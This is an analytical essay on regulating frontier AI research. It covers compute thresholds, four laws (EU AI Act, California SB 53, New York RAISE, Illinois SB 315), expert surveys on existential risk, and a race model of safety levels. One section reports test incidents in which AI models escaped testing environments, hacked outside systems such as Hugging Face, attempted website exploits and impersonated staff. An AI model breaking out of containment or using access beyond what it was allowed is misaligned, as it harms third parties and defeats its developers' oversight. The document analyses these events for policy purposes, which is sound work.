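Some methods let developers stay under the threshold without waiting for progress. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that existing thresholds attach no duties to inference. An ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately may take only 10²⁴ in one that reasons at length or makes many attempts. This hundredfold reduction equals more than four years of progress at *f* = 3. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which also cites a critic's view that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

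Legislators also have to choose what the threshold should follow. To cover a fixed level of danger, they must divide it by *f* each year. To cover only the most advanced developers, they must raise it as the largest training runs grow, by about four times a year on the figures in *From AGI to ASI*. If both thresholds started equal and *f* were 3, they would differ by a factor of 144 after two years. California chose to cover only the most advanced developers and spare smaller companies. In SB 53, the legislature acknowledged that models behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

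Ansari concludes that a compute threshold is useful for picking out models that deserve a closer look, but is not enough on its own. That seems right. The threshold is much easier to apply and harder to dispute than any direct measure of danger.

### What four laws cover

The most important laws for frontier developers are the EU's AI Act and three American state laws. The details below on New York's RAISE Act come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and those on Illinois's SB 315 come from the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

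| Law | Who has the main duties | Main duties | Enforceable |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10²⁵ FLOP | Assess and reduce systemic risks, keep models secure, report serious incidents | Since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Since January 2026 |
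| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | From January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar to California's, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | From January 2027 |

None of these laws requires permission to start a training run, and none bans a particular experiment. A California Assembly committee's analysis called SB 53 "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Under SB 53, a large developer decides in its own framework which capabilities count as dangerous and what to do about them, and it breaks the law if it ignores that framework. It may change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Civil penalties go up to $1 million, according to the American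 legislation tracker BillTrack50. That is a small sum for any company with the required revenue. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Californian and European laws treat research differently. California's SB 53 applies to developers once they start training a frontier model, and covers risks from development and internal use. Large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The EU's AI Act has lower thresholds and much larger fines, but exempts research, testing and development on a model before the developer puts it on the market.

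### Models under test that broke into outside systems

Incidents in the summer of 2026 tested these provisions. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. By September Anthropic had disclosed four incidents in which Claude models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Its report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), says that staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

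California's SB 53 requires the developer to report a "critical safety incident", which it defines narrowly. Loss of control of a model counts only if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident. A model deceiving its developer to escape controls can count without any injury, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. By Anthropic's account, its incidents met none of these conditions. OpenAI's would count only if its models had used deception of that kind.

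California's definition of catastrophic risk explicitly includes unsupervised cyberattacks and evasion of the developer's control, so its drafters foresaw roughly what happened. But they set the threshold for harm so high that developers would seldom have to report anything before a disaster. New York's law closely follows California's, so its shorter reporting deadline would probably have made no difference. An Illinois auditor might have found the configuration error, or at least asked how the company checked for such errors.

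The three incidents that Epoch AI reported in November show another gap in the reporting rules. During tests run in October by an outside company, Trajectory Labs, AI agents attempted exploits on Epoch AI's website and impersonated staff, though they obtained no private data. SB 53 places its reporting duty on the developer of a frontier model, and giving a model to another company mainly for evaluation does not count as deploying it. An evaluator that only tests other companies' models has no duty to report under that law, even though it may be the only one to see what went wrong.

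### The dispute over Europe's research exemption

The EU's AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models, asked OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about the summer's incidents. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that the office judged the voluntary replies insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test, and Constantin reported lawyers' view that the research exemption places testing outside the Act.

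The exemption does not extend to "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data. The drafters evidently had in mind a company that tries out a product in a street or a clinic. An agent that gets out of a simulation by accident is operating in the real world, but nobody planned a trial there. This is a doubtful case in Hart's sense, and the AI Office could not be sure that the limit on the exemption applies.

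Other parts of the Act favour the Commission. Developers of models with systemic risk must assess risks that arise from development as well as from sale and use. They must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold, which can be well before release. Ansari cites research that found the Act covers models that companies use internally, with narrow exceptions. And the exemption for work done before a model goes on sale does not obviously apply if the model was already on sale in Europe during a test. The Commission's case therefore looks fairly strong for models that were already on the market and weak for any that nobody outside the company could use.

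Formal investigations could begin in December 2026 or January 2027, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Publicly, the Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

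### Ways of dealing with what rules miss

A legislature can replace precise rules with a broad standard, such as a duty to take reasonable care. The legal economist Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that rules cost more to write and standards cost more to apply, so standards suit rare, varied situations. Frontier research fits that description. But people learn what "reasonable" means from court decisions, and courts may decide very few cases about escaped AI agents before a serious one occurs. In the meantime, reckless laboratories would do less than the standard required and hope to persuade a judge that it was enough, while cautious ones would do more than they had to.

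Giving regulators discretion is quicker. The Commission can declare that a model below the threshold poses systemic risk, and it can also change the threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends that a panel of experts meet regularly to revise compute limits. If regulators let a threshold drift by up to a factor of three, they would have to revise it every year at *f* = 3 and about every six months at *f* = 10. California is more cautious. Under *SB 53* (2025), the state's Department of Technology recommends changes to the law's scope, but legislators have to pass them.

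Discretion requires expert staff, and AI companies can usually pay them much more than governments can. It also lets officials act unpredictably or favour companies they know. The American order of 12 June against Anthropic's models was fast, but its legal basis was uncertain.

Under a ban with case-by-case permission, work that nobody foresaw is illegal until an official approves it, so a gap in the regulator's knowledge leads to delay instead of an accident. But a great deal of harmless work would also be delayed or never happen, because the public will blame officials for a disaster they allowed but not for a discovery they prevented. The number of decisions would also be a problem. If a laboratory's agents started 1,000 experiments a week and each application took an official two hours, that laboratory alone would need 50 full-time officials. In practice, a regulator would have to license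 whole programmes of research and leave the laboratory to handle surprises within them.

Liability makes developers pay for harm they cause, without requiring a list of dangerous acts or prior approval. It uses the developer's own knowledge, which is usually better than the regulator's. It could work well for incidents like the summer's, where the victims are identifiable and the damage is modest. The economist Steven Shavell pointed out in 1984 that liability works badly when the harm exceeds what the injurer can pay. If a company worth $1 trillion caused $10 trillion of damage, it could pay no more than a tenth, so even perfect courts would give it too little reason to be careful. Compulsory insurance would help somewhat, but no insurer could cover the rest.

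Incident reporting is inexpensive and catches problems nobody expected, if "incident" is defined broadly enough. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American pilots and other aviation staff, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for people who promptly report unintentional violations. A similar system for AI research would include near misses, such as an agent that tried to leave its environment and failed. It would also produce many trivial reports, and companies would worry about lawsuits and trade secrets. It would come too late if the first accident were a catastrophe.

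A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain required them for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. They suit new technology because the developer has to look for the hazards of its own design, including ones the regulator has never thought of. But they can also become a formality. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. A review found that its safety case had missed the danger, largely because the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe.

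These methods work better together than alone. A sensible combination would require the few largest research programmes to get permission, based on a safety case that independent experts had tried to refute. It would also include incident reporting with a much lower threshold than California's, and liability for ordinary damage. This would be expensive and still depend on what developers looked for and disclosed.

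### Whether incomplete rules are worth having

Incomplete rules on AI research are still worth having, though some people conclude that they are pointless because developers will always find the gaps. Speed limits save lives even though they don't stop drunk drivers who keep to 30 miles an hour. Suppose a rule on AI covered 70 of every 100 dangerous projects, and 20 of those 70 reorganised to escape it. The rule would still cover 50. A threshold that becomes obsolete in two years is useful until then, and legislators can replace it.

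A rule that covers half of the dangerous projects could still do net harm, but only if its side effects were very large. Politicians might treat compliance as proof of safety and pay less attention to the 50 projects outside the rule. The 20 that reorganised could also become harder to watch, for example by replacing one large training run with many small ones. Both effects are plausible, and they are good reasons to describe a threshold as only a first filter.

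The European inquiry shows another use of an incomplete law. The AI Office may turn out to have no power over the tests themselves, but the Act still allowed it to demand, rather than only request, information from two American companies about how they contain their models.

### Who decides the remaining cases

Courts and regulators make the final decision on doubtful cases, but only after someone at the developer decides that there is something to report. In California, the 15-day reporting period begins when the developer discovers a critical safety incident, so someone must first judge whether an odd event qualifies. To apply the provision on deception, that person must decide whether a model deceived its developer and whether this materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. In Europe, the developer assesses the systemic risks of its own models, and the AI Office reviews the assessment.

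Executives and company lawyers make many of these decisions, but usually only after a researcher or engineer has brought them the problem. Suppose an engineer reading the logs of a failed test notices that an agent tried several times to reach an outside address. This may be a configuration error that the engineer could fix in ten minutes and forget, or it may be the first sign of something serious, in which case the engineer should stop the test, keep the logs and wake a manager. No law describes the event, and perhaps nobody else will look at those logs. The engineer's choice will depend partly on how dangerous they think such behaviour is.

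## How dangerous AI researchers think AI is

Experts' estimates of the danger from AI differ widely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites one researcher who puts the chance of existential catastrophe from AI at 99% and another who considers it effectively zero. Surveys of larger groups also seem to contradict each other. In one, the typical AI researcher gave a 5% chance of human extinction or something similar, while in another only 3% of researchers named such a danger as their greatest worry. Much of the conflict comes from the questions, since some were about probabilities and others about worries, and the definitions of catastrophe varied greatly.

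### The 5% estimate

The best-known figure comes from a survey that Grace, Stewart and colleagues ran in autumn 2023 and reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 (15%) took part. They asked 1,321 of the participants for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

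A few high answers can raise the mean a lot without changing the median. If five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 62%, the median is 5% and the mean is 16%. The typical respondent saw a small chance of disaster, but between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome about as bad as extinction.

Grace and colleagues randomly gave other respondents different versions of the question. When they limited it to the next 100 years, the median was still 5%. When they asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by people being unable to control advanced AI, the median was 10%. It shouldn't have been higher, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. In 1983, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported a similar effect in people who judged a deadly flood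 caused by an earthquake in California more likely than a deadly flood anywhere in North America.

Most respondents (68%) thought that AI able to outperform people at every task was more likely to turn out well than badly, though nearly half of this group gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Respondents disagreed about how fast AI should progress. Slower progress would make 35% most hopeful for humanity's future, while 38% said the same of faster progress. But 70% wanted society to give safety research a higher priority.

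Katja Grace, who leads the survey, repeated it in 2024. In *FAQ* (2025), a reply to critics, she wrote that the results were "coming soon", but they do not seem to have come out. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) asked 241 language models the extinction question and still compared their answers with the 1,321 human answers from 2023.

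### Greatest worries

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), by O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues from University College London, reports a survey of researchers who had posted AI papers online since 2020. The team ran the survey in June and July 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. Of these researchers, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. The team also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted the 3,718 free-text answers into categories.

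| Greatest worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effects on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly see AI as a "normal" technology, and that public debate exaggerates how much they worry about extinction. The 3.4% of answers that named existential risk is less striking given that even the most common worry accounted for only 10.6%. The figure also depends on the categories used, because the team counted worries about alignment and control, advanced AI (2.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) separately. Together with existential risk, these make up at most 10.4% of answers, about as much as malicious use. The true share is probably a little lower, since one answer could count in up to three categories. Even so, about nine in ten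 researchers named something else.

Someone can answer "5%" to Grace's question and "misinformation" to UCL's without contradiction. A researcher might think there is a 5% chance that AI will eventually cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, and a 95% chance that AI-written falsehoods will distort her country's next election. She may worry most about the election because it is soon and the harm is almost certain. If she also expects AI to cure many diseases, she can say that its benefits outweigh its risks.

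Her answers would conflict only if "most worries you" meant the risk with the largest product of probability and severity. On that reading, a 5% chance of human extinction would almost certainly outrank misinformation. But people seldom decide what worries them most that way, and the question did not ask them to. We therefore can't tell from someone's greatest worry how large they think a risk is. The 87% who were positive about the balance of risks and benefits didn't necessarily consider the risks small, either. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists in which 41% saw both high risks and high benefits.

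Grace and colleagues asked a similar question and found much the same order of worries. They showed 1,345 respondents eleven possible harms, not including extinction, and 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, a higher share than for any other harm. The two groups of researchers may have had quite similar views.

### What counts as a catastrophe

Newer surveys have covered harms well short of extinction. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly makes forecasts for the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts from industry, academia and other backgrounds. In the panel's ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the experts estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe that killed over a tenth of humanity (more than 800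 million people at today's population) within five years.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios for 2030. In the slow-progress scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid-progress scenario, it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
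|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

An overall estimate depends on how fast AI is expected to progress. Someone who accepted the 2100 forecasts of 10% under rapid progress and 2% under slow progress, gave rapid progress a one-in-four chance and treated everything else as slow would get 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%. The experts thought smaller disasters far more likely, giving a 62% chance that, by 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. Members of the public gave 35%.

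In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and organisations added no new safeguards. AI with dangerous capabilities had the highest estimate, at 21.5% (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%). A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on a similar scale, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy.

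A loss of $100 billion is less than a thousandth of annual world output, so those percentages are less alarming than they look beside LEAP's. The experts gave environmental harm and inequality more than a 10% chance of reaching the catastrophic level even with cost-effective safeguards, but neither would be likely to kill 800 million people in five years.

The definitions don't explain the whole difference. LEAP's smaller disaster has the same financial threshold as the Delphi study's catastrophe and a far lower threshold for deaths, so it should be at least as likely. Yet the LEAP experts gave it only about a 15% to 25% chance by 2031, depending on whether their forecast for that year assumed that such an event would eventually happen. The Delphi experts gave about the same chance to a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone. They also considered intangible harms and assumed no new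 safeguards, and their figures are means, which a few high answers can raise. Saeri and colleagues warn that the percentages summarise beliefs, and that small changes to the scale could move a risk across the 10% line. The experts' ranking of the risks is probably more reliable than the percentages.

AI safety leaders gave the highest of these estimates for human extinction or permanent disempowerment. In February 2026, 59 of them were surveyed before a meeting they attended, the Summit on Existential Security. Their median estimate of the chance of either outcome before 2100 was 25% and their mean was 34%, with individual answers ranging from 5% to 95%.

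The researcher who worries about misinformation could give each of these surveys a different number. Suppose her 5% consists of a 1% chance of extinction this century, a 2% chance that people permanently lose control this century without mass deaths, and a 2% chance that either happens later. She also thinks there is a 1% chance this century that AI causes a war or an epidemic that kills more than a tenth of humanity but leaves the survivors in charge, and a 20% chance of a cyberattack within five years that costs over $100 billion.

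| Question | Survey result | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment, at any time (Grace and colleagues) | Median 5% | 5% |
| Extinction or disempowerment before 2100 (AI safety leaders) | Median 25% | 3% |
| AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 (Forecasting Research Institute) | Median 2% or 10%, depending on progress | 2% |
| Catastrophe from dangerous capabilities within five years (Saeri and colleagues) | Mean 21.5% | 20% |
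| Greatest worry (O'Donovan and colleagues) | Misinformation 8.8%, existential risk 3.4% | Misinformation |

Her answers range from 2% to 20% although her beliefs never change. The only large gap between her answers and the survey results is for the AI safety leaders. Wording can't explain that gap, because the leaders' survey asked about a shorter period than Grace did, which should have lowered their estimate.

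### Who answers

The leaders' median is high mainly because people who expect little danger from AI rarely make a career of preventing it or attend a summit about it. The figure also covers only attendees who agreed to publication. One respondent put the chance of extinction below 10% and was more concerned about disempowerment, which other respondents defined in different ways.

Surveys of event audiences are also affected by self-selection. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard University that adapted Grace's extinction question. Before the event, the audience's median answer was between 40% and 60%. The wording and date differed slightly from Grace's, but people who choose to attend an event about AI and extinction are presumably more worried than most.

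Estimates can differ even more between groups chosen because they disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes 22 experts and forecasters who discussed the risk at length. The concerned group put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%.

Broad surveys avoid choosing people by opinion, but most people they invite don't reply. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. They analysed 4,260 responses from 99,516 invitations, or 4.3%. Grace's response rate of 15% is better but still leaves plenty of room for bias.

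In Grace's survey, about 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance of extremely bad outcomes from very advanced AI. If people with that opinion were twice as likely to respond as others, the true median would be below 5%, but about 41% of researchers would still give at least a 5% chance.

Grace gives good reasons to doubt that the bias is so large. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk, and about 95% of those who answered a first question reached the end. Respondents who had thought little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines, and so were unlikely to have taken part out of concern about extinction, also gave a median of 5%. People who took their first degree in Asia responded less often and gave higher estimates, so their underrepresentation may have lowered the result.

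The date of a survey also matters. Between 2022 and 2023, the median date Grace's respondents gave for machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier, but their median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment stayed at 5%. Forecasting Research found that LEAP's experts raised their expectations of AI's effect on society between summer 2025 and spring 2026. The 2023 estimate may be too low for today's researchers, but nobody can tell by how much until Grace or someone else asks the question again.

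### Objections to probability questions

Some researchers object to asking for such probabilities at all. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read Grace's questions and declined to answer them. In the Scientific American article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many were written from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and that some required respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform people at every task. He also doubted that most respondents were analyzing the risks carefully, and wanted funding for research to assess each risk properly.

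The complaint about assumptions applies to only part of the survey. Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that such machines would exist when asking whether their long-run effects would be good or bad. The extinction question, which had a median answer of 5%, did not include that assumption. Its mean answer was 16.2%, compared with a mean of 9% for extremely bad outcomes on the conditional question, so the assumption doesn't seem to have inflated the estimate.

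Dietterich's doubt about careful analysis is harder to dismiss. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but regretted it because the questions about extinction did not specify how it would happen. Without a mechanism, two people who both answer 5% may be thinking of different events. But specifying a mechanism also has a drawback, as the higher median for loss of control shows.

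O'Donovan and colleagues object that Grace treated researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future. They think asking for a probability hides how uncertain and varied researchers' opinions are. That is a fair criticism of a headline that gives only the median, but less fair to the full results, which show a very wide spread of answers. Open questions lose information too, because someone who lists "jobs" as a worry could think the chance of extinction is 0.001% or 30%.

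Small changes in how a question is asked can greatly change the answers. In an experiment that Grace and colleagues cite, one group of college graduates first saw the odds of some rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then estimated existential risk from AI in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way, a drop that would turn 5% into about 1 in 20 million.

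Grace replies that people who mean a tiny number would more naturally enter 0% or 1% than 5%, and that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or slightly higher estimates. These points make a millionfold error unlikely for most respondents, but they don't show that 5% is an accurate forecast, and she doesn't claim that it is. She thinks the survey is useful mainly because it disproves the idea that nobody working in AI is worried about extinction.

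Readers can also misunderstand what experts were asked. An early LEAP report gave 23% as the chance that AI progress would be rapid by 2030. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the experts had instead predicted what share of panel members would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario best matched events. Someone certain that progress would be moderate might still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the wording after critics pointed out the problem.

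Probability questions are still worth asking if survey researchers ask them in several ways and publish the whole distribution of answers. The difference between 5% and 8% is not a sound basis for policy, but these results would have to be very wrong if AI researchers as a group saw no danger.

### Whom researchers trust

Researchers who see a danger decide whom to tell partly by whom they trust. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports an autumn 2019 survey of 524 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Respondents rated how far they trusted various organisations to shape advanced AI in the public's interest, from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal).

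Researchers gave their highest trust scores, above 2, to scientific associations and intergovernmental research organisations. They gave the EU 1.98 and the UN 1.74, while the American public gave the UN 1.06. Researchers working in the United States trusted the US military less than the public did, giving it 0.73 compared with the public's 1.56. Among companies, researchers trusted OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft more than most others, and Facebook and the Chinese companies least. If these attitudes have lasted, researchers would cooperate more with an international inspectorate staffed by scientists than with one that looked like part of the military.

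Much has changed since Zhang's survey measured trust in 2019, when OpenAI had only just announced that it would stop being purely a nonprofit, but newer surveys tend to ask about responsibility instead. Two-thirds of UCL's respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should answer for their effects, and a majority thought the technology industry had too much influence over research priorities. The Delphi experts assigned most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. These findings don't replace Zhang's scores, because people can hold an institution responsible without trusting it.

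The median LEAP expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, and a 50% chance by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government issued an order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count the order as a restriction on initial release, because Anthropic had already released the models.

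### Frontier companies and China

The people whose opinions matter most for frontier research are the hardest to survey. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) came closest to reaching them in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, for which they interviewed 25 participants in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies and four had done so before. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

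Most company researchers saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Participants disagreed about red lines, but almost all favoured more transparency. One said that the more concrete a red line became, "the more decoupled" it was from the danger, a problem that compute thresholds share.

These interviews are good evidence of how some insiders think, but not of how many agree. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, whom they found partly through personal contacts and partly by searching for papers on self-improving AI, so they probably reached people with an unusual interest in the subject. Surveys of industry as a whole don't settle the matter either. Researchers at companies in UCL's sample were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks, but those companies could include banks and small start-ups.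 Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that leading researchers talk of odds of 10%, 20% or higher, but researchers who publish their estimates may not be typical of their colleagues.

A proper survey could be small. If the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, as MIRI's researchers estimated, a random sample of 300 would be enough to estimate the share holding a given opinion to within about six percentage points. The difficulty would be getting a list of staff and persuading them that their employer would never see their answers.

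There is even less evidence from China. About 8% of the UCL respondents who gave a country worked there, but the questionnaire was only in English, and the published results don't report their answers separately. Zhang and colleagues left respondents working in China out of some results because there were so few. They found that researchers with first degrees from China trusted both Chinese and Western technology companies more than those with American degrees did.

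The closest Chinese equivalent to a survey of AI researchers is one of students. China Brief's *Survey* reports the answers of 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities in April 2024. Of these students, 80% agreed that AI would do more good than harm, and 7.5% thought the harms could be greater. The result is similar to UCL's for researchers worldwide, and both reveal little about how likely respondents thought a catastrophe was.

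Some Chinese scientists have expressed serious concern. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Andrew Yao of Tsinghua saying that "existential risks" need attention, and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences telling the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) believes the experts behind CnAISDA, China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, are genuinely concerned about catastrophe and may be influencing President Xi. But a Chinese professor told Field and colleagues that people on the social network Weibo dismissed the idea of an intelligence explosion or thought it was years away, and that Chinese AI companies mainly wanted to make money from applications. Prominent scientists may be much more worried than the engineers who train China's models, but no published survey appears to have asked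 those engineers.

Even with a perfect sample, none of these surveys would connect a researcher's estimate of risk to what the researcher would do at work. Zhang and colleagues came nearest when they asked how people would react if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, and 31% said they would resign or threaten to. But that question described a public controversy and a decision that somebody else had already made. Nobody has asked researchers how strange a result would have to be before they stopped a test.

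## How beliefs about danger change a race

Two simple models connect beliefs about the danger of AI to outcomes. In one, rival teams decide how careful to be, and being more careful slows them down. In the other, several well-meaning actors each decide whether to start a project, and any one of them can start it alone. Both models leave out far too much to forecast anything, but they are useful for working out which beliefs matter and whose.

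### Two teams in a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

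A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* (enmity) is how much the team minds losing. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *D*. Capability and safety are on the same scale, so *D* = 0.2 means the follower could close the gap by giving up a fifth of the full range of precautions.

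If the leader chooses safety *s* and the follower lets it win, the follower expects *s*(1 − *e*). To overtake, the follower has to set its own safety just below *s* − *D*, which gives it an expected value of almost *s* − *D*. Overtaking is worthwhile if

*s* − *D* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*.

The leader can therefore be as careful as *D*/*e* without tempting the follower to overtake. It has no reason to be less careful, since it would win anyway. Safety can't exceed 1, so the leader's level is

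*s* = min(1, *D*/*e*).

With a lead of *D* = 0.2 and enmity of *e* = 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of *s* = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. The follower's expected payoff is 0.3 whether it concedes (0.5 × 0.6) or overtakes (0.5 − 0.2), so it is just willing to concede. If the lead were twice as large, or the enmity half as great, the leader could choose complete safety. Disaster is most likely when the lead is small and enmity is high.

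### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when chance decides how capable each team is, with every level from 0 to *µ* equally likely. A high *µ* means that skill matters much more than cutting corners. They compare teams that know nobody's capability (not even their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. With *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

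| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

The race is more dangerous here when there are more teams, and when teams have more information about capability. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones cut corners, so the winner is likely to have cut corners only if all the teams are weak. When teams know everyone's capability, the winner cuts corners whenever the second team is close behind, which happens more often than all the teams being weak.

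In the paper's formulas, more information does not always increase the risk, although the abstract presents the danger of information as a general result. Ignorance is always safest, but knowing every team's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own. For two teams with *µ* = 0.5 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 50% if they know nothing, 78% if each knows only its own capability and 67% if they know both teams' capabilities. More teams can reduce the risk. When each team knows only its own capability, with *µ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because the best of five teams is less likely to be weak.

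### When both teams underestimate the danger

Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team knows the true risk. The following extension, which is not in their paper, drops that assumption.

Suppose both teams estimate the probability of disaster at *k* times its true value. Their estimate is correct at *k* = 1 and a fifth too low at *k* = 0.8. If the winner has safety *s*, the true risk is 1 − *s* and the teams estimate it as *k*(1 − *s*), so they think the winner will succeed with probability 1 − *k*(1 − *s*).

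The follower makes the same comparison as before, using its mistaken estimate. Conceding seems to be worth (1 − *e*)[1 − *k*(1 − *s*)]. Overtaking, at a safety level of *s* − *D*, seems to be worth 1 − *k*(1 − *s*) − *kD*. The two are equal when

*e*[1 − *k*(1 − *s*)] = *kD*.

Dividing by *e* and expanding gives 1 − *k* + *ks* = *kD*/*e*, and therefore

*s* = *D*/*e* − (1 − *k*)/*k*.

There is also a floor. A leader with *s* = *D* can't be overtaken even by a follower that takes no precautions at all, so it never needs to go lower. The full formula is

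*s* = min(1, max(*D*, *D*/*e* − (1 − *k*)/*k*)).

With *D* = 0.2 and *e* = 0.4 as before:

| *k* | *D*/*e* − (1 − *k*)/*k* | Leader's safety *s* | True chance of disaster | Chance the teams believe in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.5 + 0.2 | 0.7 | 30% | 38% |
| 1 | 0.5 − 0 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0.5 − 0.25 | 0.25 | 75% | 60% |
| 2/3 | 0.5 − 0.5 | 0.2 (the floor) | 80% | 53% |

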